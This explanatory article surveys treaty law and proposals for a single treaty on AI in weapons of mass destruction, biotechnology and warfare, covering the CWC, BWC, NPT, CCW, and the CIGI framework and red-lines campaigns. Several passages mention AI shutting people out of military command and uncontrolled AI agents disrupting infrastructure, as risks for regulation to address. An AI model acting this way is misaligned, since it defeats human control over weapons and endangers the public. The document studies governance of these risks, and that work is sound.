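# A single treaty on AI in weapons of mass destruction, biotechnology and warfare

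## The three fields and the law that already applies

No treaty in force governs artificial intelligence (AI) across weapons of mass destruction, biotechnology and warfare. Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. States have treaties against most of these, and older rules on how armies may fight. They negotiated nearly all of these treaties and rules before software could design a toxin or recommend a target. Several authors and campaigns have proposed closing the gaps with a single treaty covering AI that helps people make or operate WMD, AI in biotechnology, and AI in the conduct of war.

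*Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) describes the best-known WMD case. The case began as a thought experiment at the drug developer Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, with partners at King's College London and Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against such weapons. The company's generative model normally proposes drug molecules of low toxicity. The researchers instead had it look for highly toxic ones, with the nerve agent VX as a template. It produced 40,000 virtual molecules, most of them previously unidentified and some with a predicted toxicity above that of VX. The team kept the data set secret, so outsiders cannot check how toxic the molecules would be.

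In biotechnology, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025 that they had used a biological AI model (one trained on biological data, in this case genomes) to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The virus does not infect people, and such work may lead to treatments for resistant infections. The worry is that someone could apply the same method to a virus that does infect people.

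AI is already used in war. In Gaza, Israel has used a program called The Gospel to aggregate surveillance intelligence and preselect military targets. It is a decision-support system, software that analyses data or recommends targets to a human who decides. Much of the attraction for armies is speed. Reinhold and colleagues mention an American project, Convergence, that aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

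Experts disagree about how much AI has changed the WMD threat so far. Reinhold and colleagues knew of no real case of AI-assisted chemical weapons when they wrote in January 2025, and they report the objection that known agents are already toxic enough and fairly easy to make, so an attacker gains little from new ones. An attacker also has to spread the agent after making it. In 2018 a supporter of Islamic State in Germany, with no laboratory experience, made small amounts of the plant toxin ricin from instructions he got over a messaging platform. A chatbot could in principle have supplied the same instructions, but his plan for spreading the ricin might well have destroyed much of it. Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed and interviewed weapons specialists for a year and came to a similar view in *Revolution or Evolution?*, finding that the change so far is evolutionary, not yet revolutionary,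 and that many of the physical hurdles remain.

That was in September 2025, and official warnings have grown stronger since. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, convened an expert group whose report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that misuse of AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. In October 2026 an American defence official told a conference in London that "super intelligent systems" and automation were lowering the barriers to chemical weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. Neither statement measures the risk, which is probably growing, though nobody has measured its starting level well.

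### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and agreement usually comes in stages. Governments first negotiate and adopt a text. A state then signs to show that it intends to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signing obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it normally has to ratify the treaty before the rules bind it. To ratify, the government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and deposits a formal document with the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. A state that missed the period for signature can accede instead, with the same effect.

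Even a ratified treaty has no force until it meets its own condition for entry into force, typically a minimum number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which needed 65, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. A state that has formally accepted a treaty and is bound by it is called a party. Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but never ratified it, so it is a signatory but not a party.

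Companies and individuals are not parties to these treaties, which apply to them through national law. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) therefore requires each party to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory. A software firm in California would be subject to the convention only through the American statute that implements it.

A political declaration skips all these stages. Governments endorse it without parliamentary ratification, and a state that later ignores it breaks no treaty. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls on states to conduct legal reviews of military AI and build in safeguards against unintended behaviour. Reinhold and colleagues point out that such a text can still matter because it reflects what the endorsing states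 do. If states also come to act that way because they believe the law requires it, the practice can become customary law, which is unwritten and binds states generally. This is slow and depends on states continuing to behave as they promised.

### What the existing treaties forbid

The BWC and the CWC are total bans. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so states could still build and keep them. The BWC, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of WMD. Parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy or convert any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and four states that have signed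 but not ratified. The treaty has 15 articles and no inspectorate.

The CWC is longer and has inspectors. Its core ban, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *Article I*, also covers use and any military preparation for use, and parties must destroy the factories along with the weapons. They also promise never to assist, encourage or induce anyone, "in any way", to do what the convention forbids. The CWC had 193 parties in November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. Both conventions apply the same rule to every party.

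The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, works differently because it is a bargain between unequal groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for now but must not transfer them or help others to make them. All other parties promise not to acquire any. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The later Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans these weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

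The NPT prohibits non-nuclear parties from building a warhead, with or without AI, but it does not prohibit nuclear-armed parties from putting AI into their own launch systems.

Other law leaves most weapons legal and limits what armies may do with them. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a short main text and separate protocols on particular weapons. Some protocols ban a weapon outright, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently, while others only restrict how a weapon is used, such as incendiary weapons near civilians. None of the protocols deals with AI, but states have held the talks on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated) under the CCW, including those of 2026.

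International humanitarian law, the general law of armed conflict, underlies the CCW. It comes mainly from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, their 1977 protocols and custom. Armies must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These rules apply regardless of technology, so a strike that software recommended is lawful or unlawful on the same grounds as a strike from a paper list.

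Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges parties to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare before it reaches the battlefield. This almost certainly covers autonomous weapons, including their software. It is less clear whether it covers decision-support systems like The Gospel. Reinhold and colleagues report that some legal commentators would review such a system if it forms an integral part of military decision-making and makes humanitarian law harder to apply, while others would require a review only where the state has chosen to extend its reviews that far. The prevailing view is that Article 36 is not customary law and so binds only parties to the protocol, which include neither the United States nor Israel.

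### The general-purpose criterion

The BWC and the CWC ban an agent or chemical according to the purpose for which someone holds it, a rule called the general-purpose criterion. A list of banned poisons would miss any invented later. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* says the criterion was meant to cover future chemicals as well as known ones. Its example is chlorine, which industry needs in bulk but which becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people.

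The BWC's version, in Article I, bars parties from holding biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* notes that judging compliance with the convention depends partly on this test.

The CWC spells the idea out at more length. In the text on the OPCW website, Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, again "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and then only if the types and quantities fit the purpose. The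 permitted purposes are:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The convention also has three schedules, lists of named chemicals that guide inspections. The ban itself is not limited to these lists, though readers often assume it is. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed.

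If an AI model designed a protein toxin that does not occur in nature and is not listed in the CWC's schedules, the toxin would still be a toxic chemical under the CWC, because it can kill through chemical action on life processes. A defence laboratory could hold a few milligrams to test an antidote, since that purpose is permitted and the quantity is plausible for it. An army that held twenty kilograms for its shells would have a chemical weapon, and would have broken the CWC well before that, when it began developing the toxin for that purpose. The result is the same under the BWC, whose parties have confirmed at review conferences that its ban extends to synthetic toxins. Reinhold and colleagues make the general point that developing chemical weapons violates the CWC with or without AI.

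The model that designed the toxin is a file of weights, or learned numbers, and does not meet the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II. That definition covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices specifically designed to release them, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. A government could still break the treaty by using a model to develop a weapon, or by knowingly running a model for someone else's weapons programme. But a company that trains a model for drug discovery and sells access to it does neither, even if a customer uses the model to poison people without the company's knowledge.

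AI also makes the gap between the ban and the lists a bigger problem. The OPCW expert group estimates that thousands of chemicals resembling known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The ban already covers all of them as weapons, but inspectors work largely from the lists and so have much less reason to look for them.

### Where the law stops

No treaty obliges AI developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, check who uses it, or guard its weights against theft. A state could argue that its duty to prevent biological or chemical weapons implies some regulation of the tools, but neither the biological nor the chemical weapons treaty says so explicitly. The OPCW group's proposals show how little authority there is. The group discussed identity checks for users, filters against prohibited designs and evaluations before release, but it recommended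 that the OPCW's staff keep a list of vendors, try to make them more aware of the risks and promote better practice. Firmer measures are up to governments. OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slide presentation of the findings, leaves political questions to the Director-General and the states parties.

Extending the general-purpose criterion to models would be difficult because a capable chemistry model has many innocent uses, unlike twenty kilograms of nerve agent. Reinhold and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to spray pesticide over farmland with maximum effect and minimum waste. A farmer or a terrorist could ask the same question, and the developer often cannot see the user's purpose.

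The European Union's AI Act partly fills this first gap. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among these. But the Act is regional law, and states outside the EU have accepted no equivalent duty by treaty.

Even less law covers nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which states warn of, order and launch nuclear attacks. AI might give commanders a better picture of events, but it might also fail in unfamiliar conditions or be compromised by a cyberattack. Reinhold and colleagues treat catastrophic escalation as the danger to avert. The NPT limits who may have nuclear weapons but does not regulate how their owners run them. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans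 should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a political statement like those described above.

As for military AI in general, the two main European instruments on AI both avoid regulating it. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that states or companies market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, partly because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. A product with both civilian and military customers is not exclusively military, so the Act still covers its civilian uses. Reinhold and colleagues therefore expect the Act to have some effect on dual-use technology, which serves both peaceful and hostile purposes.

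The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states concerned with human rights, opened its own convention on AI for signature in 2024. It is the closest equivalent to a general AI treaty because states outside Europe may join. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence, in line with the Council's founding statute. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. A European army could therefore deploy its own version of The Gospel without either instrument applying to it.

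## Proposals for a single treaty

The idea of one treaty for several dangerous technologies predates most of the systems described above. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed a single international regime for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Grant Wilson, an associate of a research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was concerned with accidents and attacks that could kill millions of people or end humanity. He thought only bioengineering already posed such a risk. In 2011 scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets, and he found no binding international rules that adequately covered such work.

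Wilson preferred one treaty to several mainly because he expected the technologies to merge. A capable AI might design new organisms, for example, and a regulator responsible for only one of the two fields would oversee only half the problem. A treaty with an open scope could also cover dangers that nobody had identified yet, without a new negotiation each time. It had to bind every state, because researchers can move to another country. The physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to be the first person to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

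The treaty would rest on a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious hazard before scientists have settled how likely it is. Wilson wanted a duty to act, which goes further than the UN climate convention, under which states should only avoid using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A standing body of experts would decide whether the data on a technology gave "reasonable grounds for concern". If they did, every party would have to restrict or ban the technology, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability of harm, the experts would work from the worst case and require precautions of modest cost. Wilson's examples include a ban on synthesising certain lethal viruses until experts can show that a vaccine works, and a mandatory failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls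 weapons.

Wilson modelled the expert body on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces regulations. The body could impose permits, reporting duties, laboratory safety rules and bans. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous research would register internationally, give notice of certain work and open their records to inspectors. Manufacturers might have to program DNA synthesisers not to make dangerous sequences, and a subsidiary body could make scientists redact sensitive details from their publications. Laboratories that broke the safety rules would pay fines, and governments would pay for serious damage resulting from their failure to regulate. Wilson also suggested an international court where citizens could bring cases, or national "science courts" with scientifically trained judges.

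States would keep some control, since a majority of the parties, or two-thirds of them, could overrule the experts, and a similar vote could amend the treaty for everyone. Wilson's precedent for this was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which two-thirds of the parties voting can tighten production limits. Tightening those limits is a much smaller step than shutting down a line of research in biology or AI. It is hard to imagine a government with a large biotechnology industry accepting a research shutdown ordered by experts if it could overrule them only by winning a vote of other states.

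Wilson's proposal is a fairly complete outline of a laboratory safety treaty, though he did not draft its articles. But apart from the failsafe, he recommended no rules on how armies use AI, on autonomous weapons or on nuclear command.

Wilson also had to consider which international body could host the treaty. He looked at the World Health Organization but noted that it had concluded only one convention, on tobacco. In a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he and Baum also considered the UN Environment Programme, but engineered viruses and AI seemed to fall outside its mandate. Wilson and Baum thought a new international body was perhaps the best option.

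### A peace treaty with a ban on AI weapons

A working group of academics and peace campaigners has drafted a Universal Global Peace Treaty, whose parties would promise not to declare or fight wars against other states, especially nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber wars, with or without AI. The treaty would serve as an umbrella over the BWC, the CWC, the NPT and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It would enter into force once 40 states had ratified it. An optional protocol would commit states to end civil wars through negotiation, with a peace commission as arbitrator. The group would track deaths in armed conflict to see whether the treaty was working.

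The Cyberweapons and AI Convention is a companion text covering AI. Like the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), it has 15 articles. Its central article follows the BWC's formula and would ban parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining cyberweapons, or weapons based on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence here means AI at or above human level, and superintelligence means AI well above it.

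Unlike most of the broad proposals, the draft convention is written in treaty language, but it would not cover most of the AI that armies and weapons makers are likely to use soon. The Gospel, the Israeli targeting program, is neither a cyberweapon nor a superintelligence, so an army could keep it. The convention would also not cover the chemistry model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, and it has no rules for civilian biotechnology.

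For enforcement, the peace treaty relies on Article 2 of the UN Charter and on states taking complaints to the United Nations. Article 2 has forbidden states to use force against each other since 1945, but wars between states have continued, and it is not obvious what a second promise not to use force would add.

The drafters argue that states join treaties partly for self-interest and partly to keep their standing among other states. They draw on archival research into the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Britain joined despite doubts about some provisions. Officials in both countries cared how the world would see them. The drafters also hope that even a superintelligent system directed to fight for one country would treat the peace treaty as evidence of what humanity wants and hold back. The argument about reputation is reasonable, if limited, but nobody can test the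 claim about superintelligence, and a government could not sensibly rely on it.

### A framework convention with nine protocols

The most developed proposal for a general AI treaty comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims, general duties and institutions but leaves detailed rules to later protocols. Each protocol is a further agreement attached to the main treaty and binds only the states that accept it. This structure is meant to let states settle urgent matters early while they continue to argue about the rest.

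The main treaty would do little by itself. It would set the objective of "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity, along with principles such as equity, proportionality and preparedness. It would also create a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member states, and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving any further institutions to the protocols so that states can agree on the main text quickly.

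They list nine possible protocols, in three groups:

- **Sharing the benefits:** access to safe AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines; and a fair distribution of the economic gains.
- **Reducing the risks:** public safety, which includes weaponization and loss of control over AI; concentration of power over AI; manipulation by extremely persuasive AI; and military use.
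- **Deciding together:** legitimate decisions on future AI that affects everyone; and worldwide reflection on artificial general intelligence and on AI that might be sentient.

Weaponization and military use are in different protocols. The authors use "weaponization" to mean the misuse of AI to cause harm, for instance when a terrorist group or rogue state engineers a pathogen or attacks critical infrastructure with AI-built cyberweapons. Military use means what armies do with AI in war, from sensors and targeting to autonomous weapons. The authors worry that military use of AI could make war too fast for people to understand or control.

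The split between public safety and military protocols works well enough for a terrorist using a chatbot or an army using a targeting program, but a military laboratory that used AI to develop a biological weapon would seem to fall under both. Nuclear command is also hard to classify. The proposal describes AI that shuts people out of military command structures as a form of loss of control, which would put it under public safety, but a general who chooses to delegate launch decisions to software looks more like military use. Since a protocol binds only the states that accept it, a nuclear-armed state could join the public safety protocol, refuse the military one, and then argue that its launch systems belonged under the one it had refused.

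Biotechnology has no protocol of its own. AI-designed pathogens come under public safety, along with everything else that might cause a catastrophe.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the nine topics as illustrative. They say that existing agreements may partly cover some of them and that others may be "better suited to separate legal instruments", which is a large concession in a proposal for a single framework. Military AI is an obvious candidate for a separate instrument, since states have already been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW.

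### Four tiers of risk

Cass-Beggs and colleagues work out only the public safety protocol in any detail. They would negotiate it early because the possible harm is so large and might arrive within a few years, and because even rival states have an interest in avoiding it. They propose that a core group of states could start, but that the rules should eventually apply everywhere.

Parties would take on three main duties. They would not allow anyone under their control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. They would enforce common standards on AI developers and on the companies that supply computing power. And they would cooperate with checks on whether they were doing so, including monitoring of AI facilities. What a developer may do would depend on the tier into which its system falls:

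| Tier | Risk to global public safety | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions; each government regulates as it likes |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence under global standards, which may include outside safety tests and protection of model weights against theft |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
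| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards bring the risk down |

"Tolerable" is a confusing label for systems that no company or single government may build. It rests on the argument that competition makes developers cut corners on safety, so a risk that is too high when companies are racing each other could be acceptable in a joint laboratory.

Five institutions would run the system. Suppose a company planned to build a model that might help people design pathogens. A scientific commission would estimate the risk, using tests of what similar models can do and cruder indicators such as the computing power needed for training. If the scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. A political council would already have set the thresholds between the tiers. If the model fell into tier two, a national regulator accredited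 by an international agency would decide whether to license it. In a country without such a regulator, the agency would decide. If the model fell into tier three, the company would have to stop, and only the joint laboratory could build it, provided the agency recommended doing so and the council approved. An adjudicator would settle disputes between states.

The agency would also monitor governments and firms and recommend a response when it found a violation. The adjudicator could propose remedies or penalties, but the council would make the final decision, which could include sanctions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify who would sit on the council, how it would vote, or whether any member would have a veto. Whether the council ever punished a powerful state would probably depend on those details.

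Much also depends on measurements that scientists cannot yet make well. The authors compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators typically require that the chance of severe damage to a reactor core be below one in 10,000 per year. In 2024 they described methods for assessing AI risk as still at an early stage. They also admitted that tools for tracking computing power around the world needed considerable research, and that they had not settled why a state would join institutions that might limit its own technology.

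The system is meant to loosen or tighten as circumstances change. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, national governments could handle nearly everything, and the common rules might cover little more than cybersecurity and the open release of dangerous models. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, the agency would have to deny computing power to anyone outside the licensing system, and even the joint laboratory would not train the largest models it could.

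Unlike the general-purpose criterion in the BWC and the CWC, the tiers do not depend on a system's purpose. Nobody could build a tier-four system, even to cure cancer. This avoids the problem that a developer often cannot tell a farmer from a terrorist, but people would lose the benefits of the forbidden systems.

The tiers would do little to restrict AI in ordinary war. They rank systems by their danger to the whole world, and a targeting program that gets thousands of people killed in one territory might still pose a negligible risk of global catastrophe. It would then be in tier one, which has no common restrictions. Any limit would have to come from the military protocol, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose no rules for it, only the general aim of reducing global risks from military AI.

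### Limits on building AI and limits on using it

The upper tiers limit development, since they stop people from building a system for any purpose. A limit on use leaves the system legal but forbids particular uses of it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a pure example of a limit on development. It drafts a treaty for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, with some principles taken from the NPT and the CWC.

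A moratorium could stop a company from training a very large general-purpose model even if its customers were hospitals. It would not affect targeting software that already exists and needs far less computing power. Under a limit on use, armies and hospitals could both buy the large model, but armies could not let it launch missiles. Such a limit would apply only to armies, so it would not protect against a criminal who stole the model.

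In arms control, "development" has a different meaning. The BWC's ban on developing biological weapons, for example, does not stop a company from training a model to design medicines. A treaty on AI in weapons, biotechnology and warfare could therefore ban the development of certain weapons without limiting how capable AI may become. Supporters of a moratorium want to limit AI's capabilities too, but most of their arguments for doing so concern loss of control over AI, which is a different subject.

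The best-known recent campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, covers both approaches. A coalition launched it in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, to ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. A red line is a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers divide their examples of red lines into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave.

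Their examples of forbidden uses include:

- delegating nuclear launch authority, or other critical decisions in nuclear command and control, to AI;
- deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- AI that deceives users into thinking they are talking to a person;
- AI that generates sexual abuse material of children;
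- superhuman persuasion that manipulates large populations.

On behaviour, they would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The call also lists engineered pandemics among the dangers that advanced AI could worsen.

These are only examples, as the campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The call also does not create an institution or specify consequences for states that cross a line. This probably helped the organisers gather such a broad list of supporters, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons or surveillance can still sign, but it leaves nearly all of the difficult negotiating for later.

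The campaign launched with the support of more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations, and later reported more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. Some serving legislators and officials signed as individuals, but the list includes no national government.

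It is unclear how far governments have acted on the request. The organisers cite earlier agreements between states as evidence that red lines are feasible, in particular the American and Chinese position on nuclear launch decisions and a text against social scoring and mass surveillance that all 193 UNESCO members adopted. Both came before the campaign, and the American and Chinese position has none of the enforcement that the signatories want.

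Other proposals cover only warfare. Begishev (2026), in *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*, proposes a convention on autonomous weapon systems alone. Okaiyeto and others (2026) propose a convention on AI warfare. A narrower treaty can be more precise about what it forbids, and its supporters do not first have to agree on who licenses chemistry models or shares the profits of AI. However, biotechnology, and civilian tools that could help people make WMD, would need a separate treaty.

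### How the proposals compare

The broad proposals differ most in what they leave out:

| Proposal | Fields it reaches | Main bans or duties | Bodies and enforcement | Draft articles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology; hardly any rules for war | Precautionary restrictions, registered laboratories, redaction of dangerous research | Expert body with regulatory powers; inspections, fines, courts | No |
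| Universal Global Peace Treaty and companion convention | War and WMD; no rules for civilian biotechnology | No wars between states; no cyberweapons or superintelligence weapons | Complaints to the United Nations | Yes |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | All three, in two different protocols | Licences, joint development or prohibition, depending on risk | Council, commission, agency, laboratory and adjudicator; possible sanctions | No |
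| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Nuclear command and autonomous weapons as examples; pandemics as a danger | An agreed list of prohibitions, still to be negotiated | Enforcement demanded but not designed | No |

Only the CIGI proposal includes all three fields in one legal structure, but its military part is a heading with no rules under it. Wilson came close to combining AI and biotechnology but left out the conduct of war. The peace treaty drafts combine war and WMD but would place no duties on a company selling access to a biological AI model.

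A newer plan, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), recommends combining scattered initiatives in one framework instrument with annexes that governments would negotiate. It responds to unequal benefits from AI, control over the infrastructure AI depends on, and conflicting national rules, rather than to weapons. Many governments may find these problems easier to discuss than their weapons programmes, but an instrument built around them would not obviously address nerve agents or targeting software.

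All of these plans came from researchers and campaigners rather than governments. The peace treaty's drafters acknowledged that they still had to interest states in it, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues listed work with states as a next step. Most of the plans also give little legal detail. Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that very few proposals for governing AI have discussed treaty design, and that researchers have neglected framework conventions in particular.

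## How a main treaty with protocols would work

States usually choose a framework convention when they agree that a problem exists but not yet on what each must do about it. Most experience with this method comes from environmental law.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas explain that the main treaty normally sets the overall aims and some general duties, such as taking "measures" towards those aims. Even if these duties are vague, they bind the parties as soon as the treaty enters into force. The treaty also creates a conference of the parties, which organises the negotiation of protocols, and a secretariat, which does the administrative work.

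After that, each state decides separately whether to join each protocol. Usually only parties to the main treaty may join a protocol. A party that declines a protocol keeps its general duties and its seat at the conference.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The nearest model in arms control is the CCW. Its main text, in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), has 11 articles and does not restrict a single weapon. It deals mostly with how states join, propose changes and leave, and it obliges them to teach the convention to their armed forces. The restrictions are in five protocols:

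- **Protocol I:** weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect;
- **Protocol II:** mines and booby traps, with a stricter amended version from 1996;
- **Protocol III:** incendiary weapons;
- **Protocol IV:** blinding lasers;
- **Protocol V:** unexploded shells and other explosive remnants of war.

A state that joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) must accept at least two of its protocols and may accept others at any time. The minimum prevents governments from joining without accepting any rules on weapons, but they can still avoid the rules they like least. The UN disarmament office's table *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* shows that, as of March 2025, 121 of the convention's 128 parties had accepted Protocol I, 117 the protocol on incendiary weapons and 111 the one on blinding lasers. Only 99 had accepted Protocol V, so nearly a quarter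 of the parties had no duties under it.

If an AI treaty copied this rule and had one protocol for each of its three fields, a state that wanted no limits on its use of AI in warfare could accept the protocols on WMD and biotechnology and reject the one on warfare. The drafters could prevent this by making the warfare protocol compulsory, but some states would then refuse to join the treaty at all.

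A state's duties under the CCW also depend partly on its enemy. Under Article 7, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still observe it among themselves. They must observe it towards the other side only if that side agrees to apply the same rules and notifies the UN. Villalobos and Maas describe framework conventions as creating duties that hold whatever other states do, which is only partly true of the CCW. With a clause like Article 7, a protocol on autonomous weapons would not protect the soldiers of a state that had refused it, although the general law of armed conflict still would.

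The 1980 text created neither a regular conference nor a secretariat, and the parties added both later. The amended mines protocol has its own yearly conference, and the CCW's support unit prepares the documents for it, according to United Nations conference papers. The members of that protocol also moved the deadline for their annual reports to 31 March to match the one under Protocol V, according to the United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database*. Even these small savings would be harder to arrange between unrelated treaties.

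### A hybrid with some rules from the start

Villalobos and Maas worry that international AI law will split along political lines. The United States and its allies might write a treaty on the safety of AI models that preserved their technical lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might write another that put more weight on sharing the benefits. One main treaty with general duties could include both groups, and smaller states would be assured of a place in later negotiations.

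Their other argument for two steps is about timing and rests on the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can still steer it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched. A detailed AI treaty written too early might also stay in force for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Protocols let states wait for better evidence.

But states may never get beyond the main treaty's vague duties. A government can treat the general duty as all it owes, or ratify the main treaty and then refuse every protocol. Villalobos and Maas note that most framework conventions have weak mechanisms for implementation. Treaties on WMD tend to have stronger mechanisms and to put more of them in the main text. The NPT, for example, requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, or international checks on their nuclear material.

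Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid. The main treaty would have a wide scope, with detailed duties from the start where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent, since it has detailed rules on moving waste across borders but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Under the proposal, an institution would check compliance from the beginning. If states refused that, the treaty should at least contain a basic compliance system that the conference could develop without a new protocol. The treaty would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods, and leave room for others. States that complied would get better access to markets and to the benefits of AI.

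The hybrid works only if governments agree on enough to put in the main text. Villalobos and Maas cite 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a sign of agreement. But the American-led resolution with that phrase in its title covers only non-military AI, so it is poor evidence of agreement about weapons. Villalobos and Maas also suggest an early ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead or that people could very easily misuse. Governments whose companies are building such systems would probably not see this as common ground.

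The law on biological and chemical weapons is a better candidate. Almost every state has already promised not to develop either kind of weapon by any method. The main treaty could confirm that this promise covers development with AI, and few governments could object. Confirming this would add little to the bans, but it would give negotiators an agreed starting point for rules on the AI tools.

### How long protocols take

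The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which entered into force slightly over three months after its parent treaty. Villalobos and Maas give the gap as four months and contrast it with much longer gaps under the conventions on climate change and biological diversity. Because entry into force also depends on how quickly states ratify, the table adds the time between the adoption of the parent treaty and the adoption of the protocol, to the nearest half year.

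| Main treaty | Later agreement | From adoption to adoption | From entry into force to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | 2½ years | About 4 months |
| UN climate convention (1992) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 5½ years | 11 years |
| UN climate convention (1992) | Paris Agreement (2015) | 23½ years | 22 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol (2000) | 7½ years | 10 years |
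| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Nagoya Protocol (2010) | 18½ years | 21 years |

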